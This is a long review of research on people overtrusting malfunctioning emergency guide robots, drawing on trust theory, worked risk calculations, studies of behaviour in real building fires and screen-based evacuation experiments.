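# Overtrust in malfunctioning guide robots during emergency evacuations

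## What emergency guide robots are and when trust in them is too much

An emergency guide robot is a mobile robot that shows people the way to an exit or leads them there during an evacuation. Engineers have worked on these robots since about 2011, mainly for buildings that hold many people, such as offices, schools, shopping malls and residential towers. In their experiments, some people followed a guide robot they had just watched make mistakes, even when they could have left by an exit they knew.

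Many of these experiments follow a similar sequence. A robot leads a visitor through a building to a meeting room and makes mistakes on the way. While the visitor fills in a questionnaire, an alarm goes off. Outside the door, the robot stands in smoke, pointing away from the exit the visitor already knows. When researchers staged a fire at Georgia Tech with real alarms and artificial smoke, nearly everyone followed the robot or stayed beside it. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on simulations they had run on ordinary computer screens. In a recent immersive virtual reality study led from the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five participants followed a robot that had lost its way and said so, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

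### Why put a robot in the corridor

A fire alarm warns people of danger but doesn't tell them what to do, and many assume it is false and do nothing. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Alan Wagner, a roboticist at Pennsylvania State University whose name recurs throughout this literature, presents robot-guided evacuation as a research problem in its own right. He notes that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. He argues that fixed equipment may also give people wrong information about the emergency. In 2001, announcements in the World Trade Center told evacuees to go back to their desks. An ordinary exit sign keeps pointing to a door even when smoke or a crowd has blocked it.

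Human helpers can adapt, but they take time to arrive and put themselves at risk. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2013), in *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, argued that guidance robots could reduce the danger to both evacuees and first responders. In July 2025, a fire at Gabriel House, an assisted living facility in Massachusetts, killed ten residents. Many of the victims had limited mobility and could not get through the narrow hallways once the main elevator failed. Motivated by this fire, Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance*, built a robot to open doors ahead of evacuees and fetch equipment for busy responders.

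A guide robot could save time by shortening pre-evacuation time, the interval between the first alarm and the moment a person starts moving to an exit. Wagner thinks this is more realistic than saving time by taking people to a nearer exit than the one they would have chosen. Unlike a siren, a robot can go up to stragglers and address them individually.

### What the robot has to get right

The robot must sense its surroundings, choose a route, catch people's attention and convey a direction, and it can fail at any of these.

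Snowdy and colleagues' robot maps the space with a laser scanner and searches camera images about eight times a second for doors, door buttons and people. A "behaviour tree", a hierarchy of possible actions that the software rechecks every tenth of a second, then selects whether to press a door button, give way to someone or drive through. The system succeeded in 68 of 75 trials with the physical robot and 29 of 30 in simulation. The failures included two cases in which a person held a door only partly open, and the robot classified the door as shut and tried to press the button. In four others, it failed to recognise the object it was supposed to fetch because of clutter or poor light, both of which are common in a burning building.

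Choosing a route is a separate problem, since the shortest path may run through the fire. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step* (2026) describes an AI model that identifies safe routes through a single-storey floor plan during a fire. The team that built it, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is working on a multi-storey version. Wagner notes that a robot with an outdated map could, in the worst case, guide people to an exit that no longer exists.

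Wagner and his co-workers tested how clearly six robot designs conveyed directions by asking people to interpret the robots' instructions in simulation. A moving base with a changeable display and two gesturing arms was the clearest. The researchers found little difference when they repeated the test with video of a real robot, and again with the robot physically present. So people understand a robot's gestures about as well in person as on screen, although their willingness to act on them may differ.

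Wagner distinguishes possible systems by how far the robot accompanies people. The simplest moves to a fixed spot, such as a corridor junction, and directs people as a police officer directs traffic. Several such robots can pass people from one junction to the next. The most demanding system is "shepherding", in which the robot leads evacuees all the way to the exit and can change course as the fire spreads. In a screen-based comparison, far more people followed a shepherding robot than robots that passed them between junctions, but as of 2021 Wagner knew of no shepherding robot outside simulation.

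Two of Wagner's design principles for evacuation robots can conflict. The first is to do no harm: having no robot is better than having one that adds to the danger. Another is that the robot should look and sound authoritative, with beacon lights, forceful gestures and commands, because it can't save people who ignore it. But whatever makes people obey a working robot will presumably make them obey a broken one too, and Wagner warns that evacuees may follow a robot that is faulty or lost.

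Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) argue in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* that robots should concentrate on keeping out of the way rather than guiding people, because legal liability and problems of trust, including overtrust, largely rule out an authoritative role. They had 56 people escape down a virtual hotel corridor containing four robots. Participants liked it best when the robots moved aside and least when they drove down the middle toward the exit. This finding is useful for delivery robots caught in an evacuation, but it does not show that people would be safer without a guide, because the experiment compared ways of yielding and included no guiding robot.

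### Trust as a belief about risk

Judging whether people trust a robot too much requires a definition of trust. The one most used in this field comes from *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), which defines trust as a belief that another agent will act to reduce one's risk in a situation where one has put one's outcomes at risk. The definition is adapted from older ones, including Mayer's work on trust between people, which describes a willingness to be vulnerable, and Lee and See's work on automation, which describes an attitude. Wagner and colleagues replaced vulnerability with "risk" because a robot's software can compute a risk, and chose "belief" because a belief can inform a probability.

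They also state conditions that a situation must meet before it calls for trust. Applied to the corridor, they come out as follows:

- If the person follows, the outcome depends on whether the robot guides well.
- If the person takes the known exit, the outcome does not depend on the robot.
- Good guidance is better for the person than the known exit, and the known exit is better than bad guidance.
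- The person thinks it sufficiently probable that the robot will guide well.

These conditions depend on the person realising that there is a choice, because someone who sees only one way out is not deciding whether to trust the robot.

The conditions fairly closely match how people ordinarily use the word "trust". In one study, 128 people recruited online read short stories about investing, hiring and finding a way out. They agreed in 93% of responses that the stories meeting the conditions involved trust. Agreement fell to 66% for stories in which the theory ruled trust out, apparently because some readers saw trust for reasons other than the payoffs.

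Wagner and Nayyar (2018), in *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, describe overtrust as trust that does not match the true risk, where risk is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, credit them with the resulting definition, that a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the harm that could come from following it, the probability that its recommendation is faulty, or both.

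Overtrust has no settled definition. The research agenda *Overtrusting robots* states that the field lacks conceptual clarity and a shared framework, and Wagner (2024), in the talk abstract *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, refers more loosely to people relying on robots "when they should not". The two-part definition is more precise because it places the error in the person's estimate at the moment of choosing. Under this definition, a person can overtrust a robot that happens to be right, and following a robot into a dead end is not overtrust if the decision was reasonable when the person made it.

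### How reliable the robot has to be

The numbers in this example are illustrative; no experiment produced them. Suppose the known exit takes 60 seconds to reach. The robot's route takes 20 seconds if the robot is right. If it is wrong, the detour, the smoke and the chance of injury together cost the equivalent of 300 seconds. Write *p* for the probability that the robot is right. The expected cost of following is then

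20*p* + 300(1 − *p*) = 300 − 280*p*

and following pays only if this is less than 60, which means

*p* > (300 − 60) / (300 − 20) ≈ 0.86.

A robot that is right four times out of five is not reliable enough to follow in this case, because it can save 40 seconds if it is right but add 240 if it is wrong. As the potential delay from a wrong route increases, the accuracy needed to justify following the robot approaches 100%.

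| Cost of a wrong route (seconds) | Following pays if the robot is right more than | Tolerable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% of the time | 50% |
| 300 | 86% | 14% |
| 600 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 4% |
| 3,600 | 99% | 1% |

There is no agreed number of seconds that a death should count as, but any large figure leads to the bottom of the table. The calculation also assumes a person who cares only about the average result, and a cautious person would set a higher threshold. Wagner and colleagues account for caution with a separate risk-aversion term, and they leave "sufficiently probable" as an unspecified constant. The threshold gives that constant a value in this one case. In a 2014 paper, Robinette, Wagner and Howard had already modelled an evacuee's choice with tables of outcomes, which they combined in a weighted sum and proposed to calibrate through internet surveys.

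The threshold depends just as much on the alternative. If the known exit takes 200 seconds to reach instead of 60, following the robot is the better choice if it is right more than 36% of the time. A visitor who doesn't know where the exits are may reasonably follow a fairly unreliable robot, so an experiment provides little evidence about overtrust unless its participants knew of another way out.

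A mistake on the way to the meeting room should lower a visitor's estimate of *p*. Suppose, again for illustration, that nine in ten guide robots work properly and give correct directions 95% of the time, while the rest are faulty and give correct directions half the time. Before the visitor sees the robot perform, *p* should be about 0.9, just over the threshold. One error makes it slightly more likely than not that the robot is faulty and lowers *p* to 0.71. The expected time is then about 100 seconds for following the robot, compared with 60 for the known exit. A second error lowers *p* to 0.54.

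Both forms of overtrust fit this account. One visitor disregards the error, still believes *p* is 0.9, and expects to be out in under 50 seconds. Another fully accounts for the error but thinks they would lose only 100 seconds to a wrong turn, and so expects to get out about as quickly. Both follow the robot, but for different reasons, so a remedy that works on one, such as a warning that the robot is unreliable, might not work on the other.

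The drop from 0.9 to 0.71 depends on the assumption that the same fault causes the robot to get lost on a tour and to give bad directions in a fire. A visitor might reasonably suppose that the robot has a separate, better-tested emergency program, and would then have less reason to lower the estimate.

### Following is evidence of trust, and no more than that

Experimenters cannot see *p*, so most of the studies measure where people go. Wagner treats the percentage of people who follow as a measure both of the robot's usefulness and of people's trust in it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) lists whether a person follows, for how long, and how quickly the person gets out. Behaviour is a good measure because, in a real fire, going the wrong way puts people in danger whatever they are thinking. A forced choice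 also avoids people's tendency to pick the middle of a rating scale. Wagner also found that what people say about their own behaviour often conflicts with the recorded tracks of their movements, some of which start towards the robot's exit and then turn away to follow a crowd.

But people sometimes follow a robot they don't trust. In an early experiment with an on-screen maze, Wagner and colleagues paid participants a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly and let them choose whether to use a robot guide. After a bad first round, people reported that they had lost trust in the robot, but many used it again in the second round because, according to their comments, they thought a poor guide was better than none. The threshold calculation leads to the same conclusion for anyone without a good alternative. Wagner and colleagues also cite a study in which a robot asked to be let into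 a locked dormitory. Of the fifteen people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, thirteen let it in.

Self-reported trust, measured by questionnaire, can also mislead because people may infer their trust from what they just did. After the staged fire at Georgia Tech, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they were reasoning backwards in this way. Many had not noticed the exit sign, so their situation did not meet the conditions for trust, and the researchers concede that whether trust entered into the decision is "open to debate".

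Holbrook and colleagues nevertheless count following a robot's poor recommendations as overtrust in itself. They took precautions to help justify this. Before the emergency, their virtual robot tells participants that they may use any exit at any time and has them lead the way out of a building. In a control condition, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows where people go without it. These precautions make it hard to argue that followers did not know they could leave, but they do not show how likely followers thought the robot was to be right, or how bad they thought the consequences of a wrong turn could be.

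## What people do in real building fires without a robot

To measure how much a robot changes where people go, researchers need to know where those people would have gone without it. They can run the same emergency in a virtual building with the robot switched off, but they can't rerun a real fire. Psychologists and engineers have studied real fires since the 1950s through survivors' accounts, public inquiries and surveys. They have found that few people panic. Most lose time working out whether there is a fire, and many then leave the way they came in.

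### How researchers reconstruct a fire

Researchers have used survivors' statements to police to work out how people escaped serious fires. The environmental psychologist Jonathan Sime (1984), in *Escape Behavior in Fires*, analysed statements from Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man where a fire killed 50 people in August 1973. For a later Home Office project, summarised in *Human Behaviour in Fires* (1992), Sime and three co-workers coded statements from other British fires using a list of 57 actions. For four of the fires, they also traced each person's path on the architects' plans and measured it.

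Police take these statements for their own purposes, so they rarely include how long anything took. They also cover only some of the people present. Sime had statements from 75 of the 200 to 300 people in one Summerland bar, and from about a quarter of those in a burning Woolworth's in Manchester. The evidence leaves out people who died after obeying a bad instruction or ignoring a good one, so it is hard to tell whether survivors' accounts make obedience look safer or more dangerous than it was.

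Surveys reach more people but mostly cover milder fires. *An Overview of Behaviour in Fires* (Canter, 1996) describes a survey in which five English fire brigades handed out questionnaires at fires they attended between 1977 and 1980. Most of the 578 returned questionnaires concerned minor daytime fires in homes, and none came from a fatal fire. To get exact timings, Sime's team set off fire alarms during lectures at Portsmouth Polytechnic. Observers and cameras could record every student, but there was no fire.

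### Few people panic, and many wait

Fire researchers use "panic" to mean irrational flight in which people look after only themselves, which is narrower than the everyday sense of any frightened rush for the door. Sime argued that building regulations had been based on an unexamined fear of such flight, and that this fear led designers and managers to think it best not to warn the public until they were sure of the danger.

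The Summerland statements give little support to that fear. Of the people who were with their whole family when they first learned of the fire in the main hall, 68% reached an exit with the family still together. Of 30 people separated from family members at that point, half found them before reaching an exit. The American researcher John Bryan surveyed guests after fires in large hotels and, in Canter's summary, found no panic. Guests knocked on doors, let strangers into safer rooms and rescued one another. *Gaps in Human Behaviour in Fires Research* (Kinkel, van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of the World Trade Center attacks of 2001, the Station nightclub fire of 2003 and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 confirm these earlier findings.

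Some evidence suggests that people do panic. The Summerland inquiry attributed some deaths on an open staircase to people being pushed off in "congestion and panic", according to *There Are to Be No Villains, Just Human Error*, a University of Birmingham account of the disaster. But the crowd on those stairs had received almost no warning. The fire began in a kiosk outside shortly before 7.40 pm and burned for about 20 minutes before it entered the building. Staff who knew of it made no announcement in that time, people were still paying to come in, and nobody at Summerland called the fire brigade until 8.01. By the time flames broke through the wall, running was a sensible response. The finding that panic is rare therefore depends partly on a definition that excludes people who run for good reason. For a guide robot, it matters more that people in this state could still look for their children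 and choose between exits, so they could presumably understand directions.

The delay before people move is better documented than panic. In the second Portsmouth lecture study, students in one theatre took an average of 31.7 seconds to start moving after the alarm sounded and another 13.9 seconds to get out. In the other theatre, the figures were 33.2 and 15.8 seconds. The delay therefore made up about two-thirds of the total time. Sime thought the share was usually larger in major disasters, where staff were slow to warn the public.

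Those students heard an alarm, but in the survey that Canter reports, only 22 of 578 people named an alarm as the first cue. Far more noticed a smell (144) or a noise (99), and many thought it insignificant. 240 people became sure there was a fire by investigating, and 146 because someone told them. After a fire in an American nursing home, researchers interviewed 22 residents and found that 14 had not been convinced by the noises they heard. One resident closed the door to keep out the noise of the alarm bell. Even among the twelve who heard others shouting "fire", six did nothing.

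Canter's group also counted what people did before deciding to leave in four fires in public buildings, including Summerland and the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which burned in 1977. They classed 289 of 633 actions as ineffective, mostly because people delayed or misread the situation. A waitress at Beverly Hills saw smoke in the front bar, thought it peculiar and carried on to another room. In a Liverpool department store, customers queued to pay their restaurant bills, and one woman banged the floor with her stick and demanded the manager when a waitress asked her to leave. Canter suggests that people are reluctant to interrupt an activity with a fixed order, such as a meal. However, the researchers knew how each fire ended when they classified these actions, and continuing with lunch is much more understandable if the smoke seems to come from the kitchen.

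### How other people's calm delays action

People who are unsure whether something is wrong look at how others are reacting. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in 1968 by letting smoke into a room where participants were waiting. According to *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, 75% of the participants who waited alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who waited with two actors who had been told to ignore it.

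In a third condition, three ordinary participants waited together, and the usual figure for this condition is 38%. That figure is easy to misread as the share of individuals who reported the smoke. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, gives the underlying numbers: there were 24 people in eight groups, and three of them reported it. Three out of 24 is 12.5%, so the 38% must be the share of groups in which anyone spoke up. If each person had been as likely to act as someone waiting alone, the chance that at least one of three would report the smoke would have been

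1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

People in groups were also slower to report the smoke. Half of those who reported it while alone did so within about two minutes, but only one of the 24 people in groups reported it within four minutes of noticing it.

The experiment measured whether people reported smoke, which is a smaller step than leaving a building, and the participants were strangers. Canter notes that families with a clear leader may follow that person instead of waiting to see what others do. Still, the result helps explain why people in a group can sit through an alarm that each of them might have acted on alone.

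The same influence may affect experiments on evacuation. In a 2026 bachelor's thesis at Lund University, Siljehav Ozimek and Nilsson exposed 54 people to a fire alarm in virtual reality, one group with a researcher in the room and one without. More participants reacted to the alarm when the researcher was absent, which brought the results closer to those of an earlier real-world experiment. A researcher who stays calm could be acting as a passive bystander. Participants might also assume that the researcher will tell them if the alarm matters, which would be an example of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which people infer what the researcher wants.

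### Leaving by the way they came in

Sime's alternative to the panic account was an "affiliative" model, in which people under threat move toward familiar people and places. The best-known test of the model comes from the Marquee Showbar at Summerland, a large room with its entrance in one corner and a signed fire exit in the opposite corner. The entrance led back to the open staircase that most customers had climbed, while the fire exit led to a service staircase that few had ever used.

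Of the 61 customers in Sime's sample, 37 headed for the entrance and 24 for the fire exit. Of the 14 staff, one headed for the entrance and 13 for the fire exit. Nine customers went toward the entrance although they were closer to the fire exit.

These figures don't fully separate the effect of habit from that of position. Eleven of the 14 staff were already at the fire-exit end of the room, so habit and position both gave them reason to go that way. Customers had also chosen where to sit. Parents whose children were playing elsewhere in the building all sat in the half nearer the entrance, and people separated from their companions nearly all left by the entrance. In a 1985 paper on the bar, Sime accepted that proximity mattered and argued that ties to companions and familiar routes had influenced both where people sat and how they left.

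Being with companions could be dangerous too. All 13 people from the Showbar who died were with their group when they learned of the fire. Everyone who was separated from their group survived, apparently because concern for the others made them move sooner.

People in other fires also tended to use routes they knew. In the Manchester Woolworth's, 71% of the public in Sime's sample used the staircase that customers normally climbed from the street to the restaurant. Staff were more likely to use a different one. In Canter's survey, 302 of the 340 people who answered and left (89%) used their normal exit. The survey figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the fires were in houses and flats, which may have had only one practical way out.

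Smoke can reverse the pattern. In a nurses' home where smoke eventually blocked the main stairs, 28 of the 50 survivors used the emergency staircase and only seven used the main one. In a seaside hostel, smoke came up the main staircase, and most of those who could leave their rooms took the fire escape at the other end of the corridor. But in the four fires for which Sime's team measured distances, between 25% and 57% of the occupants entered the smoke, and on average they went at least 15 metres through it. Walking into smoke during an experiment is therefore not unusual behaviour, whether or not there is a robot to follow.

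### When people do as they are told

The Portsmouth lectures come closest to measuring the effect of an instruction. The two theatres were identical except for where their exits were. In the front theatre, the entrance and the fire exit were both at the back, and students rarely used the fire exit. In the rear theatre, the fire exit was at the front beside the lecturer, and students often left by it after lectures. Sime's team ran the evacuation twice, a year apart, with different first-year students.

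| Theatre and study | Which exit the lecturer told students to use | Students | Left by entrance | Left by fire exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, first study | None named | 56 | 55% | 45% |
| Front, second study | None named | 63 | 62% | 38% |
| Rear, first study | Fire exit | 77 | 0% | 100% |
| Rear, second study | None named | 74 | 30% | 70% |

In the first study, the rear lecturer told everyone to use the fire exit and walked over to it, much as a guide robot would, and every student left that way. Without that direction, 70% did. The direction seems to have changed the route of about three students in ten, though the comparison is between different classes in different years. Following a lecturer to a door that students could see and often used is also easier than following a robot that points away from the known exit.

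People may also leave faster when someone tells them to. In the first study, the last student left the front theatre about three minutes after the alarm. In the second, both lecturers knew about the alarm beforehand and had orders to tell the class to leave, and the last student was out of the front theatre within a minute and a half.

At Summerland, the Showbar's manageress, Pauline Wynne-Smythe, stood near the fire exit and directed customers through it. In the half of the room nearest to her, 59% of the customers in Sime's sample remembered staff telling them to use that exit, compared with one person in the other half. At least five other employees gave instructions, but most just told people to leave, without saying which way to go. *There Are to Be No Villains, Just Human Error* concludes that the manageress chose correctly, because the fire took longer to reach the service stairs than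 the open ones. Even so, 12 people died on the service stairs or in rooms off them. Smoke got into the stairwell through an opening that staff had cut to make it easier to carry crates, and someone had padlocked the doors nearest the bottom. A guide who picks the better exit can still send people into danger if they don't know the state of the route.

Other instructions at Summerland failed. As a crowd built up at the main entrance, where one of the two pairs of doors was locked, the house manager and a doorman tried to send people down a staircase behind a door marked "Private". Hardly anyone went, because the main doors were only about 30 feet ahead. Earlier, the general manager had told onlookers to leave the terrace where the kiosk was burning. They were reluctant, so he pushed them back into the building, and seconds later he saw smoke and flames inside. Both instructions conflicted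 with what people could see, and the people on the terrace were right to resist theirs.

Staff at the American nursing home gave a vague instruction to leave, which residents took to mean by the centre stairs. Sixteen of the 22 people interviewed went that way, toward the fire and in some cases past the burning room, although emergency exits were within feet of their own doors. The other six needed help from the fire brigade. Residents were following the instruction, but they also saw others taking the centre stairs and were used to taking them themselves. On ordinary days, anyone who used another staircase set off an alarm and got a severe reprimand from staff.

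In the most notorious cases of wrong advice, people were told to stay where they were. Wagner cites the World Trade Center announcement of 2001, and at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017 the official advice was to "stay put" in the flats while the building burned. The number of deaths is not a measure of how many people obeyed, because smoke and blocked routes can also keep people inside. Advice to stay is also easier to follow than a robot, because people already tend to wait. A robot has to get them moving and then lead them somewhere they wouldn't otherwise have gone.

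Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested instructions to move in *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment*. They put 131 people through fire scenarios in a virtual underground station and recorded 1,048 choices of exit. Fire wardens' instructions and other passengers' movements both significantly affected which exit participants chose. The wardens were either station staff or firefighters, and their influence could vary with how much authority participants thought they had. This bears on Wagner's principle that an evacuation robot should look and sound authoritative, although the experiment involved only human wardens.

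### What these fires predict for a guide robot

No theory of evacuation is good enough to give exact rates, so the predictions are rough. *Appendix B1 Resident decision making*, part of a UK government research project, describes existing knowledge as a set of piecemeal "behavioural statements". Kinkel and colleagues found 37 gaps in the research, 16 of them about cognitive factors, including how people make decisions before and during an evacuation.

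A visitor whom a robot has just led to an unfamiliar meeting room usually knows only one way out, the way they came in. The customers in the Showbar were in a similar position, and 61% of them headed back toward the entrance. In the front lecture theatre, where nobody named an exit, the share was between 55% and 62%. Without guidance, most visitors will probably go back the way they came, after a delay that may last longer than the walk. The share is likely to be higher if they haven't noticed another exit and lower if there is smoke on the way back.

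A confident instruction should be able to override this habit if it comes early and names a specific direction. It should work less well if the known exit is in plain sight, as the main doors at Summerland were. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) states that most people in emergencies comply closely with directions. That is too strong for Summerland, but it fits the paper's own trial, in which 12 of 14 people followed a robot to a more distant and unfamiliar exit. Nearly everyone in the staged fire at Georgia Tech also followed the robot or stayed with it.

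These rates are high for a machine, but at least as large a share of people followed the lecturer at Portsmouth. A high rate of following could mean that people treat a robot like any other guide who seems to be in charge, without any special faith in robots. It is harder to explain why people would keep following a robot after it had made mistakes. The fires offer little evidence on this, because neither the lecturer nor the bar manageress had just got lost in front of the people they were directing.

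## Screen-based simulations in which a robot's mistakes cost it followers

Engineers at Georgia Tech used screen-based simulations to study how people respond to a robot guide that has just got lost in front of them. Participants saw virtual buildings on an ordinary monitor and moved through them with the arrow keys. Most were willing to follow an unfamiliar robot, but many stopped following it after it had led them badly.

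### Fifteen volunteers in a virtual mall

The earliest of these studies, *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (Robinette and Howard, 2012), had no deliberately faulty robot. Volunteers were emailed a link to a simulated shopping mall with three marked exits. They walked from the front entrance to a spot near the back, where smoke filled the view and they received a message to evacuate. Each volunteer did this seven times in random order, once with no robot and once for each combination of two robot designs and three exits. One robot was as tall as an adult, with red stripes, exit signs and a fire department logo. The other was a white cylinder with an arrow on top.

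All fifteen volunteers followed the robot in at least two of the six scenarios that included one, and five followed it in all six. Robinette and Howard had expected few people, if any, to follow every time. The striped and white robots got almost the same ratings. It is unclear whether the robots saved time, because only one of the six comparisons with the no-robot scenario was significant at the 5% level, and the averages included people who had ignored the robot.

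Six volunteers said they followed the robots until they understood the building, then took whichever way seemed fastest, as the threshold calculation would predict. Four said they lost trust in the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit for one farther away. The researchers had planned those routes, but in a real fire an evacuee could not tell a detour around danger from a mistake. Volunteers suggested that the robot should give a reason. All fifteen volunteers were male students, and they had more practice in the mall than an evacuee would get, so the percentages do not reliably show what the public would do.

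### Making the directions clear

If people can't tell where a robot is pointing, their refusal to follow it is weak evidence about trust. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2014) therefore compared six versions of a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot 42 centimetres tall, in *Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations*. They recruited 192 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person watched videos of one simulated version giving four instructions (go left, go forward, turn around, stay put), seen either from nearby or from farther down a hallway, and picked the meaning of each instruction from a list.

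| Version of the robot | Instructions understood |
|---|---|
| Moving base alone | 28% |
| Base with a fixed "emergency guide" sign | 18% |
| Fixed sign and one arm | 59% |
| Fixed sign and a tablet showing arrows and words | 61% |
| Fixed sign and two arms | 71% |
| Fixed sign, two arms and a tablet | 76% |

Everyone understood the tablet from nearby. From a distance, nobody could read it and most people didn't realise it was a screen, so arms worked better. The difference between two arms alone and two arms with a tablet was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The fixed sign may have made the bare robot harder to understand, because it partly hid a sensor that people had used to tell which way the robot was facing.

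People who couldn't understand an instruction tended to guess that they should follow the robot. A robot that gives unclear instructions might therefore attract people it was supposed to send elsewhere, and an experimenter could mistake their confusion for trust.

The screen results helped the researchers decide which robots to build. In *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (2016), Robinette, Wagner and Howard describe narrowing seven virtual designs to four real robots, which 64 people judged on video, and then to three, which 48 people judged in person. They dropped the tablet-only version because people couldn't read the tablet from a distance.

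Understanding was similar on screen, on video and in person, with one exception. For the robot with two arms and no tablet, it fell from 83% on screen to 56% in person, mostly because of the "turn around" instruction. The participants were standing along a wall, so the robot seemed to be pointing at them, and they guessed that they should follow it, stay put or come forward. Robinette and colleagues treat this as a peculiarity of the room, but a real building could easily cause the same confusion. They used a two-armed robot with emergency signs as the guide in their later simulations.

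### Two mazes, with or without a guide

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports experiments on how a robot's performance affects people's willingness to use it again. Participants had to find the only exit from a maze of virtual offices, then do the same in a second maze. Before each round, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Depending on the group, the robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered and got there in about 90, or stopped in a corner well short of it. It performed the same way in both rounds, which participants didn't know in advance.

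The researchers ran two versions of the simulation. In the first, 106 people could earn a bonus of $1 a round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the second, 129 people received a flat $2 and had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency, with a countdown in the middle of the screen. In the first round, 85% of people chose the robot in the bonus version, compared with 70% in the survival version, where many wrote that they would not trust a machine with their life.

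In each version, 90 people used the robot in the first round, 30 for each type of performance. The table shows what they did in the second round.

| What was at stake | Robot's first-round performance | Used the robot again | Said they had trusted it in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Efficient | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Roundabout or stopped short | 70% | 40% |
| Survival | Efficient | 97% | 90% |
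| Survival | Roundabout or stopped short | 50% | 35% |

Everyone in the table had already chosen the robot once, so its use could only stay the same or fall. The best measure of a mistake's effect is therefore the gap in use between people who had a good robot and people who had a bad one. That gap was 13 percentage points when a bonus was at stake, which could be chance, and 47 points when survival was at stake, which is far too large to be chance. Whether the bad robot had wandered or stopped short made almost no difference.

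The half who went back to a bad robot in the survival version were not necessarily overtrusting it. The researchers had told participants that people typically survived with a good robot, typically did not with a bad one, and survived about half the time without any robot. If *p* is again the probability that the robot guides well, using it improves the chance of survival when *p* is above 0.5, a much lower threshold than the 0.86 in the corridor example. Someone who started out confident in the robot could reasonably use it a second time.

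In both versions, people most often said they returned to a bad robot out of curiosity, which would probably matter little in a real fire. Some preferred a poor guide to none or expected the robot to improve, and a few had not realised that it had done badly.

People's choices generally matched the trust they reported. The researchers measured the match with a phi coefficient, which is 0 if two yes-or-no answers are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. In the second round, it was 0.42 with a bonus at stake and 0.75 with survival at stake. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), reports that 26% of people in the bonus version and 12% in the survival version used the robot in that round without reporting trust. Robinette and colleagues conclude that a cash bonus is a poor substitute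 for danger in research on trust.

That conclusion is plausible but not secure. The survival version changed more than the stakes, because it also had a strict time limit and a different robot, with arms and emergency signs. People also answered the trust question after the second maze, when a bad robot had already failed them twice. The question asked about trust at the moment of choosing, but some people probably answered with hindsight. One participant in the survival version who reported trusting a bad robot explained that they had trusted it not to find the exit.

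These experiments tested only failures that people could recognise. In pilot studies, the researchers tried four other failures and dropped them because participants took too long to realise anything was wrong. Some followed an endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes, and others did not understand that a robot repeatedly bumping into a wall was stuck.

### A tour, an alarm and a marked exit

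*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used a set-up closer to a visitor's situation in a real building than the mazes, where nobody knew a way out and people chose the robot from a menu before the clock started. A robot led each participant through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through and around another room. The participant said whether the robot had done a good job, then read that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly.

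Participants had 30 seconds. The robot directed them to an unmarked exit, while a clearly displayed sign pointed to another exit about the same distance away. They could also go back to the main entrance. The instructions stated that they could take any route and that their $2 payment did not depend on it.

In the emergency, 71% of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour. In the first group, 66% reported trusting the robot, compared with 21% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in following runs from about 31 to 63 percentage points, so the detour almost certainly had a large effect. The staged fire result is so surprising because, on a screen, one poor tour was enough to make most people choose another exit.

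Some of those who still followed may not have noticed a mistake, since 36% of the people who took the detour said the robot had done a good job. The procedure may also have made the effect larger. Asking people to judge the robot just before the alarm drew attention to its performance, and telling them any route was allowed reminded them that they had a choice. Both may have been demand characteristics, suggesting that the researchers were interested in whether people would reject the robot.

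The exits people chose differ sharply from those chosen in real fires. The same study tested apologies, promises and other messages from the robot, and across all conditions 149 of 319 people did not follow it. Of these, 126 took the nearby marked exit and only 11 went back to the main entrance. At Summerland, by contrast, most of the Showbar customers in Sime's sample headed back toward the entrance. The virtual office had a conspicuous exit sign, and its visitors had no companions to look for and no habit of using the entrance, which probably made it unusually easy to leave without following the robot.

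### What a screen study can and cannot show

The main advantages of screen studies are scale and control. Wagner and colleagues report more than 2,168 participants in four years of research on trust and evacuation, far more than they could have led through a smoke-filled building one at a time. Online recruits are also more varied than the students who usually volunteer on campus. A simulated robot makes the same mistake for every participant, whereas physical robots add unplanned errors. When Robinette and colleagues showed people real robots, they had to repeat three of the 56 demonstrations, one because the robot's arms were out of sync.

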